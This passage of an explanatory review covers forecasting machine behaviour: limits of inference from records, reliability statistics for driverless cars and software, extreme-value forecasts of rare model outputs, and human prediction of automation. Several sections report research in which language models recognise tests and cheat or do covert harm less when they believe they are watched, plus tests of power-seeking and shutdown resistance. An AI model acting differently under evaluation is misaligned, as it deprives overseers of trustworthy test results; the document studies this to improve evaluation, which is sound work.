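The second row allows the AI to misplace up to 0.1 of the total probability for each treatment. The figures in that row come from a random search through such models, so the true minima are slightly lower. In the third row, the AI might count only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of patients as successes for treatment 1. With no other constraints, the lowest gap is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64.

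An agent may also fail to notice small differences between its options. If the AI reliably prefers the better treatment only when the gap is more than 0.1, the observer needs a lowest gap above 0.1, instead of above zero, to predict its preference. In the earlier calculation, the share of patients already at level 1 would have to exceed 73% instead of 67%.

Knowledge of causes has the opposite effect. Suppose the observer and the AI both know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. Patients whom the drug brings to level 1 will then respond like those who were already there, so treatment 1 will always work and treatment 0 will work half the time. The gap is 0.5, and the observer can be certain that the AI will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues assume only that there is no such hidden factor among patients who are alike in some other measured respect, and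 show that even this weaker assumption narrows the bounds.

### How far do these limits reach?

The theorems concern what an observer can rule out, which is a stricter standard than forecasting better than chance. Someone who sees that treatment 1 has always worked at level 1 might reasonably think there is an 80% chance that the AI will choose it. But that figure depends on a judgement about which internal models are common, and the observer cannot get that judgement from the record, just as a million regular flashes could not rule out a delayed switch in the lamp.

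The limits also apply only to observers who have nothing but a record of behaviour. An observer who could look inside the AI and see what it predicts for patients of type 3 could immediately tell model A from model B. Huang and colleagues take a step towards this by checking whether a known mechanism is still operating.

More seriously, many machines do not maximise anything. The greenhouse window opens above 25 °C whether or not that is good for the plants. An observer who knows that a machine follows a fixed rule like this can predict its behaviour better than the theorems suggest, because the rule also covers weather that has never occurred. Predictions may be worse than the theorems suggest if the machine's aims are inconsistent. Even when 90% of patients were already at level 1, the proof that the AI will avoid treatment 0 fails if the AI sometimes picks the option it expects to be worse.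 A language model that handles one request sensibly and a reworded version of it badly may be closer to a machine with inconsistent aims than to a perfect maximiser.

When a machine's record is not enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, an observer can create those conditions and watch. A hospital could test the AI on invented patients who take the second drug. This works only if the AI treats invented patients as it would treat real ones.

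### Tests as a change of conditions

A machine can respond to signs that it is being tested, and so behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

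If the record contains only tests, the reasoning behind Theorem 1 applies to any machine that can tell tests from ordinary use. The lowest possible result of each decision in ordinary use is 0 and the highest is 1, whatever the tests showed, so the observer cannot rule out any result. A forecast from tests therefore needs a further assumption, either that the machine cannot tell a test from ordinary use or that it behaves the same way in both. Researchers have recently checked both assumptions for language models.

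Language models can often recognise a test when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each of six groups of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

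Counting how often models mention a test without being asked is a poor way to estimate how often they recognise one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an observer who counted only those would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

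How often models recognise that they are being tested also depends on the test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports results from Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that used fictional scenarios in which something threatens a model's goals or continued operation. Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for awareness in these scenarios. Chinese models' scores had risen from near zero to close to those of US models within a few months.

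Looking inside a model gives only a partial answer. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in each of six models that separated test questions from real conversations, with an AUC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which answers did give a sign. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a request to be a test, without otherwise saying so. None of the three kinds of instrument they tried on the model's internal activity consistently did better than chance at predicting when the § would appear.

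### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model's behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, because some models behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that models do more covert harm when researchers remove their awareness of a test, and less when researchers add it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small experiment on a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

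OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and true and false descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. In Dennett's terms, the observer has to ask what the model believes its task is, as well as whether it has noticed the test.

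However, Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of models with public weights. For the newest models, outsiders often lack the figures needed to judge how much awareness of a test changes behaviour. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 connects this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the report for giving little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

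Test results may therefore be too favourable for one model and too harsh for another, so an observer cannot correct them all by the same amount. Finding the right correction for a particular model requires comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, which is impossible before release. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

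### Borrowing inputs from real use

One remedy is to build the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often these replies showed 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the counts with what happened after the new model's release. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of such simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

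The forecasts were useful but uneven. The method correctly predicted a rise or a fall for 12 of the 13 types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, compared with 7 for a conventional set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Its worst forecast concerned a model that used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the surroundings, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

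They also tried the method on public conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. Averaged over three releases, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Even recent conversations come from people who were using the previous model. If a new model can do things that the old one could not, people will start asking for those things, and the old conversations will contain few such requests.

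## How much testing does it take to forecast rare behaviour?

Even when conditions stay the same, a record may be too short to show how often a machine does something rare. Suppose a delivery robot has crossed 1,000 roads without an accident. Only about one in 23,000 robots with an accident rate of 1% per crossing would do that, so an observer can safely rule out that rate. But the observer can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, because more than a third of robots with that rate would also have no accidents in 1,000 crossings.

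### The rule of three

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, which means they rule out any failure rate that would produce so clean a record less than one time in 20. If a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

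For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the highest rate that the observer cannot rule out is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For the robot, the limit is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. One accident would have raised the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two to about 6.3/*n*. The limit is only a ceiling, so the robot might have 30 accidents in its next 10,000 crossings, or none.

The rule fails if the trials are not independent. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 100 questions, each worded ten different ways, and gets no bad answers. If the wording never affects the result, the tester has run only 100 independent trials, so the limit is 3% rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give. Repeating the same input on a deterministic machine in the same state gives no new information.

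### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet has no higher a death rate, its owner needs a record without a single death over

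ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. More common events take far less driving to forecast. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

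A clean record is the best case, but any large fleet will eventually be involved in a death, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive before an observer can measure its death rate to within 20%. The relative error of a count of *x* events is about 1.96/√*x*, so the observer needs (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars. A safer fleet would take longer because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

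Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers also takes a lot of driving if the difference is small. By the same approximation, a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate must drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that it is safer.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this by the rule of three, a maker would have to run the equipment for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with a single copy.

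A program does not wear out, and it either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't, but its failures look random because its environment supplies inputs irregularly. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli therefore treated software failures statistically. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

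Butler and Finelli then examined shortcuts. One is to fix faults, record how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage of debugging and on fewer than 0.1% five stages later. A line fitted to these results suggests that each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter. If the program handles ten inputs a second, the line reaches the required rate after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would appear only once in about 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, so finding it would take around 340,000 years. The extrapolation saves almost no testing time, because the last faults are nearly as rare as the failures the engineers want to rule out.

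Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, which a tester can show with 30,000 hours of failure-free testing. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. But different teams' programs may well mishandle the same input. If each version has a 1% chance of failing when another does, the chance of a joint failure rises a hundredfold, to 3 in a million. Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can establish independence by experiment at such low rates, since joint failures are as hard to observe as failures of the whole system.

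Testing faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testers can expect to see a one-in-a-billion failure within about 16 months. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so faster testing saves much less time.

Such software may still be safe, because a machine can have a tiny failure rate that nobody could demonstrate before the machine entered service. Strigini (2025) notes that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe.

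### How much does earlier evidence help?

Engineers usually know things about a system that its test record doesn't show, such as how its programmers worked and how their earlier products performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test record. The engineer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it using the test results.

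Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also published in 1993, first consider an engineer who treats every failure rate as equally likely. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, this engineer's probability that the system will run for another *t* hours is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. This prior also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t*<sub>0</sub>. Without a prior, the rule of three gives only how often higher rates would produce a clean record, not the probability that the rate is below the limit.

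An engineer with some faith in the system can express it with two numbers, *a* and *b*. They carry the same weight as having already seen *a* failures in *b* hours, and the probability becomes

((*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub>) / (*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*))<sup>*a*</sup>

Littlewood and Strigini ask what an engineer must have believed before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. One answer is a prior with *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837. An engineer with that prior gave the system a 45.8% chance before any testing, so the test added only about four percentage points. Other answers require a starting belief even closer to 50%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior, so an observer who doesn't hold that prior has no reason to accept the conclusion.

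Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good engineering practice is evidence that a program has no faults at all. Suppose an engineer thinks this is 90% likely. If the only fault the program might have would cause a failure every 1,000 hours on average, 3,000 hours without a failure raise the probability that it is fault-free to 99.4%. If the fault would cause a failure every million hours on average, the same test leaves the probability at almost 90%. A forecast of rare failures therefore depends mainly on what the engineer believed before the test, even when the test is long enough to detect common ones.

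### Robotaxis after 271 million miles

Driverless taxis have now travelled far enough to answer some of Kalra and Paddock's questions. Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to the end of June 2026. It compares all their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected from human drivers on similar streets. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published. The last row uses the same national death rate as Kalra and Paddock.

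| Event | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Crash in which an airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Head-on collision in which an airbag opened | 13 | 9 |
| Deaths | about 3 | no separate figure |

The first three differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo has also driven enough miles to show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. There have been too few head-on collisions to tell whether the cars' rate differs from that of human drivers.

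Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show that their death rate is no higher than the national rate. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving them, this would take 275 million miles, and they have driven 271.3 million. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. The national rate is also a rough standard for these cars, because it includes motorways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

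Showing that a rate is low takes fewer events than measuring it precisely. With only three crashes in the serious category, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15% of the human rate. The cars are clearly safer than human drivers on this measure, but an insurer forecasting the cost of next year's serious crashes still faces a wide range of possible costs.

Results for single cities can look more certain than they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. By the rule of three, the rate there could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Its cars also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, but they had driven 67.1 million miles there, so the upper limit is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

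When crash counts are in the hundreds, an unfair comparison between Waymo and human drivers is a bigger worry than chance. Waymo raised the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower.

Outside researchers have found a similar pattern. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the institute considers Waymo's data promising but narrow, and that an insurers' association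 still wants claims data on how often losses occur and how much repairs cost.

These figures support a forecast only for similar cars on similar streets. None of the five areas gets much snow, for example, and the cars are changing too. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it had begun testing its sixth-generation system in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. The old miles count towards a forecast for that car only if an observer has good reason to think it drives at least as safely as the cars that produced the record. Fixing a fault does not always provide such a reason. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs reach a stage where a further fix is as likely to make them less reliable as more reliable.

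### Making dangerous situations common

Most miles on the road are uneventful and so reveal little about crashes. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*. One way round it is to simulate traffic in which dangerous situations are common, then correct for how rare they really are. Each simulated failure receives a weight:

weight = chance of the situation on real roads / chance of the situation in the simulation

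estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failures / number of simulated runs

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and a driverless car crashes in 1% of those cases. Its true crash rate from this cause is one in a million encounters. In the simulation, the other driver cuts in sharply in half of the encounters, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. 10,000 runs will produce about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million. To see 50 crashes of this kind on real roads, the observer would need about 50 million encounters.

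In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to decide when simulated drivers should do something dangerous. They trained the system only on critical moments. Their method measured crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

The correction works only if the observer knows how often each situation occurs on real roads. If drivers really cut in once in 5,000 encounters, the estimate in the example is half what it should be. The simulated drivers and sensors must also behave like real ones. A poor guess about which situations are dangerous makes the estimate erratic. Runs without a cut-in have a weight of about 2, so a single crash in one of them would make the estimate about 200 times higher.

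Leaving a situation out altogether is worse, because no number of test runs will then bring it into the estimate. For instance, simulating one car at one dark junction could not have revealed the backlog of requests that Waymo's cars created during the San Francisco power cut.

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests of software feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment then became more important. If there is a 1% chance that the program checking the answers cannot detect a certain kind of mistake, even a billion runs with no reported errors would not change that chance.

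### Forecasting from near misses

Language model developers have a similar problem of scale. If 3,000 test queries produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, a model that handles a billion queries a day would give a million dangerous answers daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a test with no dangerous answers by measuring how close each query came to producing one.

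A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that produced a refusal may have a small chance of producing something dangerous next time. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, *p*. They forecast the highest *p* among a large number of future queries in five steps:

1. Measure *p* for each test query, either from the probabilities that the model gives to the words of a particular harmful answer, or by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones.
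2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
5. To forecast the riskiest of *n* queries, extend the line to a share of 1/*n* and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern is the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line in step 4 approximately straight.

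A straight line means that −ln *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast shrinks it by a quarter again at each further step:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
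|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −3.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −2.5 | about 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024 and their base models, with queries asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Some very large misses must have raised that average, because 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. That share rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries of the highest probability among 90,000.

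Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The same line can also forecast how many queries will be risky. Jones and colleagues used it to estimate the share of queries whose probability of producing a revealing keyword was above a threshold, such as one half, when too few test queries had crossed that threshold to measure the share directly. These estimates were off by a factor of six or seven on average. Estimates from the bell curve were off by a factor of at least 2,000, because small errors about the riskiest queries lead to huge errors about how common such queries are.

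A developer may care most about the chance of at least one bad answer in all. For queries with elicitation probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, this is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

The chance of getting at least one bad answer can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Forecasts of this overall chance from 1,000 test queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

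A model can word dangerous instructions in many ways, not just in one specific sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer to any query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also forecast whether any query would produce such an answer more than half the time, and 75% of those forecasts were correct.

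They also looked for misaligned choices, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. When no instructions in the test sample had made the model prefer the misaligned option, the forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently in open-ended work.

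The method relies on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can tilt the line, and if all ten use the same trick, they reveal little about other tricks. Future queries must also come from the same mix as the test queries, but people who want dangerous answers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues checked the line only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. They expect it to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has yet shown that it stays straight that far. They suggest continuing to measure the highest probabilities after release, which would include new kinds of query as people start to use them.

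Extrapolation also requires near misses. Like the combination lock, a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase may produce none. If none of the test queries contains the phrase, the ten riskiest don't show what the phrase would do, and the line forecasts only the kinds of failure already in the sample.

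## Who forecasts machines best: users, other programs or the machines themselves?

Most forecasts of what a machine will do come from users, who make them quickly and from memory, while developers can run thousands of tests first. A pilot expects an aircraft to level off at the altitude on the dial, and a shopkeeper expects a chatbot to add up a column of figures correctly. Another program that has analyzed the machine's past behavior might forecast better than users do, and so might the machine itself, if it can report what it would do.

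### Surprises in the cockpit

In *Predictability as a Metric of Automation Complexity*, Hansman and Vakil (1997) proposed judging an airliner's flight management system, the computer that steers the plane along a programmed route, by how well pilots can anticipate what it will do. A system that often surprises its pilots scores poorly, and the tester doesn't need to know how the software works. They wanted to find the functions that most affect predictability, so that designers could change them and instructors could teach them better. In *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues*, Vakil and Hansman (2000) suggested that the way aircraft switch between modes, such as climbing and holding an altitude, may have contributed to some accidents.

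Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots why an aircraft had done something unexpected although its automation was working properly. The 178 usable replies varied greatly with the event:

| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the approach to a runway | It met the beam at too sharp an angle, as a human pilot might | 83% |
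| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | It had already entered a mode that ignores new altitudes | 49% |
| Flew straight on when the pilot ordered a turn just after take-off | It does not turn below a certain height | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | The change of runway left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| Missed a height restriction on the way down | Its hidden calculations depend on its position, height and speed | 21% |

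Pilots gave the best explanations when the automation faced the same difficulty as a person flying by hand, and the worst when the answer depended on data they could not see. Flight experience had no measurable relation to the quality of the explanations. Commanders had flown about 10,900 hours on average and first officers about 2,400, but commanders still rated the system as more predictable than first officers did.

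These pilots were explaining events, not forecasting them. Someone who can't explain a surprise after reading what happened probably wouldn't have predicted it, although people sometimes forecast what a machine will do from habit, without understanding it.

### Feeling able to predict a machine

The commanders' ratings suggest that people can feel better able to predict a machine without understanding it better. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire to measure this feeling. They cut 60 candidate statements to six with help from experts and test readers. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the average is the score.

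| Aspect | What the two statements cover |
|---|---|
| Overall | The system behaves predictably; I can tell which responses are likely |
| Epistemic | I have seen enough responses to predict it; its past responses show me what to expect |
| Aleatory | I can tell the reasons for its decisions; its behaviour has a consistent pattern |

In the first study, 200 people saw examples from a fictional program that labelled coloured shapes A or B. The study had five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and in whether the same shape always got the same letter. Participants predicted the labels of three more shapes and then filled in the questionnaire. Their questionnaire scores differed clearly between the versions, so people do have some sense of when an unfamiliar machine is hard to predict. But they hardly separated the reasons. The scores for the three aspects had correlations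 of about 0.9 with one another, so people who thought they had seen too few examples also tended to call the program inconsistent.

The second study, with another 200 people, used a working program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It adds up a fixed score for each word, so it makes mistakes that a person can learn to expect, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Everyone saw the same 20 examples, half of them misclassified, and then predicted how the program would classify new sentences. Some participants also saw how much each word counted, as either coloured highlighting or a bar chart, and some could try sentences of their own. Two groups had versions that added random noise to the word scores.

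| Change | How predictable the program felt | How often people predicted it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting instead of bar charts | More predictable | No significant difference |
| Random noise | No significant difference | Less often |

The drop in correct predictions is unsurprising, because noise makes any forecaster less accurate. But people did not notice that the program had become harder to predict, even though the examples included repeated sentences that could reveal its inconsistency. The highlighting and the bar charts carried the same information, and the experiment can't show whether one format raised people's confidence or the other lowered it.

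Across all 200 people, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how well people felt they could predict the program and how well they did. After adjusting for trust and other ratings, Schuff and colleagues found that people who felt more able to predict the program were moderately better at it, and that people who trusted it more were worse. Neither result is safe to rely on, since each group had only 25 people and the first result appears only after the adjustment.

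Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants judged each review for themselves and assumed that the program would agree. Participants could not do this with the coloured shapes. People may make the same mistake with a chatbot that discusses familiar subjects in fluent prose, and Hong and Roth's participants did become much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations without predicting it noticeably better. Schuff and colleagues have not yet tried their questionnaire on a language model.

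### What one answer tells people about the next

Users also predict a machine's behaviour by generalising from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this generalisation in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

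For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict with an AUC of 0.81 which pairs would change people's minds. It predicted that a wrong answer would do so 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a right answer.

These habits work badly when a model's abilities don't go together as a person's would. Llama-2, a 2023 model, solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of the players in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one. People who had seen the right answer became more confident that Llama-2 would answer the other question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

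A more capable model can do worse in use, because people choose what to ask it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its owner knows this and asks it nothing else, so all its answers are right. Another model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Its owner assumes that any model that can do advanced calculus can also do elementary calculus, asks equal numbers of all three types of question, and gets wrong answers a third of the time.

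Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, using BERT to stand in for people. Their score is higher when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubt answers that turn out wrong. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally, but lowest, at 0.379, when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might for someone who would act only on near-certainty. The highest score at that weighting was only 0.392, for the much smaller Alpaca. Because the score then depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, both figures mean that people would have given those wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. GPT-4's last place therefore matters less than people's failure to doubt the wrong answers of any of the models.

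*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, another 2024 study, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues in Nature, found no level of difficulty low enough for people to count on a correct answer. Newer models also gave plausible wrong answers where older ones had avoided the question, and people checking the answers often missed the mistakes. The models in both studies are now several generations old. Later work suggests that such failures are more predictable than they look if the forecaster measures several kinds of difficulty instead of one.

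### Training one program to forecast another

An assessor learns to forecast another program from a record of its past successes and failures. Building one takes four steps:

1. Give the model thousands of questions and record whether it answers each one correctly.
2. Describe each question as a list of numbers.
3. Fit a program that turns those numbers into a probability of success.
4. Test it on questions that it has not seen.

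Much depends on the description in step 2. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each question by what it demands of whoever answers it, using 18 scales that each run from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work has its own scale because ten easy sums need no more mathematical ability than one, but give ten chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number records how hard it is to guess the answer.

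The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and the researchers then tested 15 language models on those questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a question that demands 4 on it, even if the model meets the question's demands on every other scale. A user can follow this reasoning, which is seldom possible with a trained predictor.

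For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. They compared it with a random forest that received a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model that they had trained to predict success from the full text. The figures are AUCs, averaged over the 15 models with more weight for the more accurate ones:

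| What the predictor uses | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The full text, read by a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained language model, but fitting the forest took four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the language model took 300 hours on a specialised chip. The ratings were most useful on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the predictor that used word summaries did slightly worse than guessing. That predictor had probably learned which topics went with success in the old benchmarks, and those links did not hold in the new ones. The forest's predicted probabilities differed from the real success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar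 tasks and four on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after the work appeared in Nature, reports that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure is probably an AUC rather than the share of forecasts that were right, since the 2025 version of the work reports AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUCs were 0.85 and 0.84.

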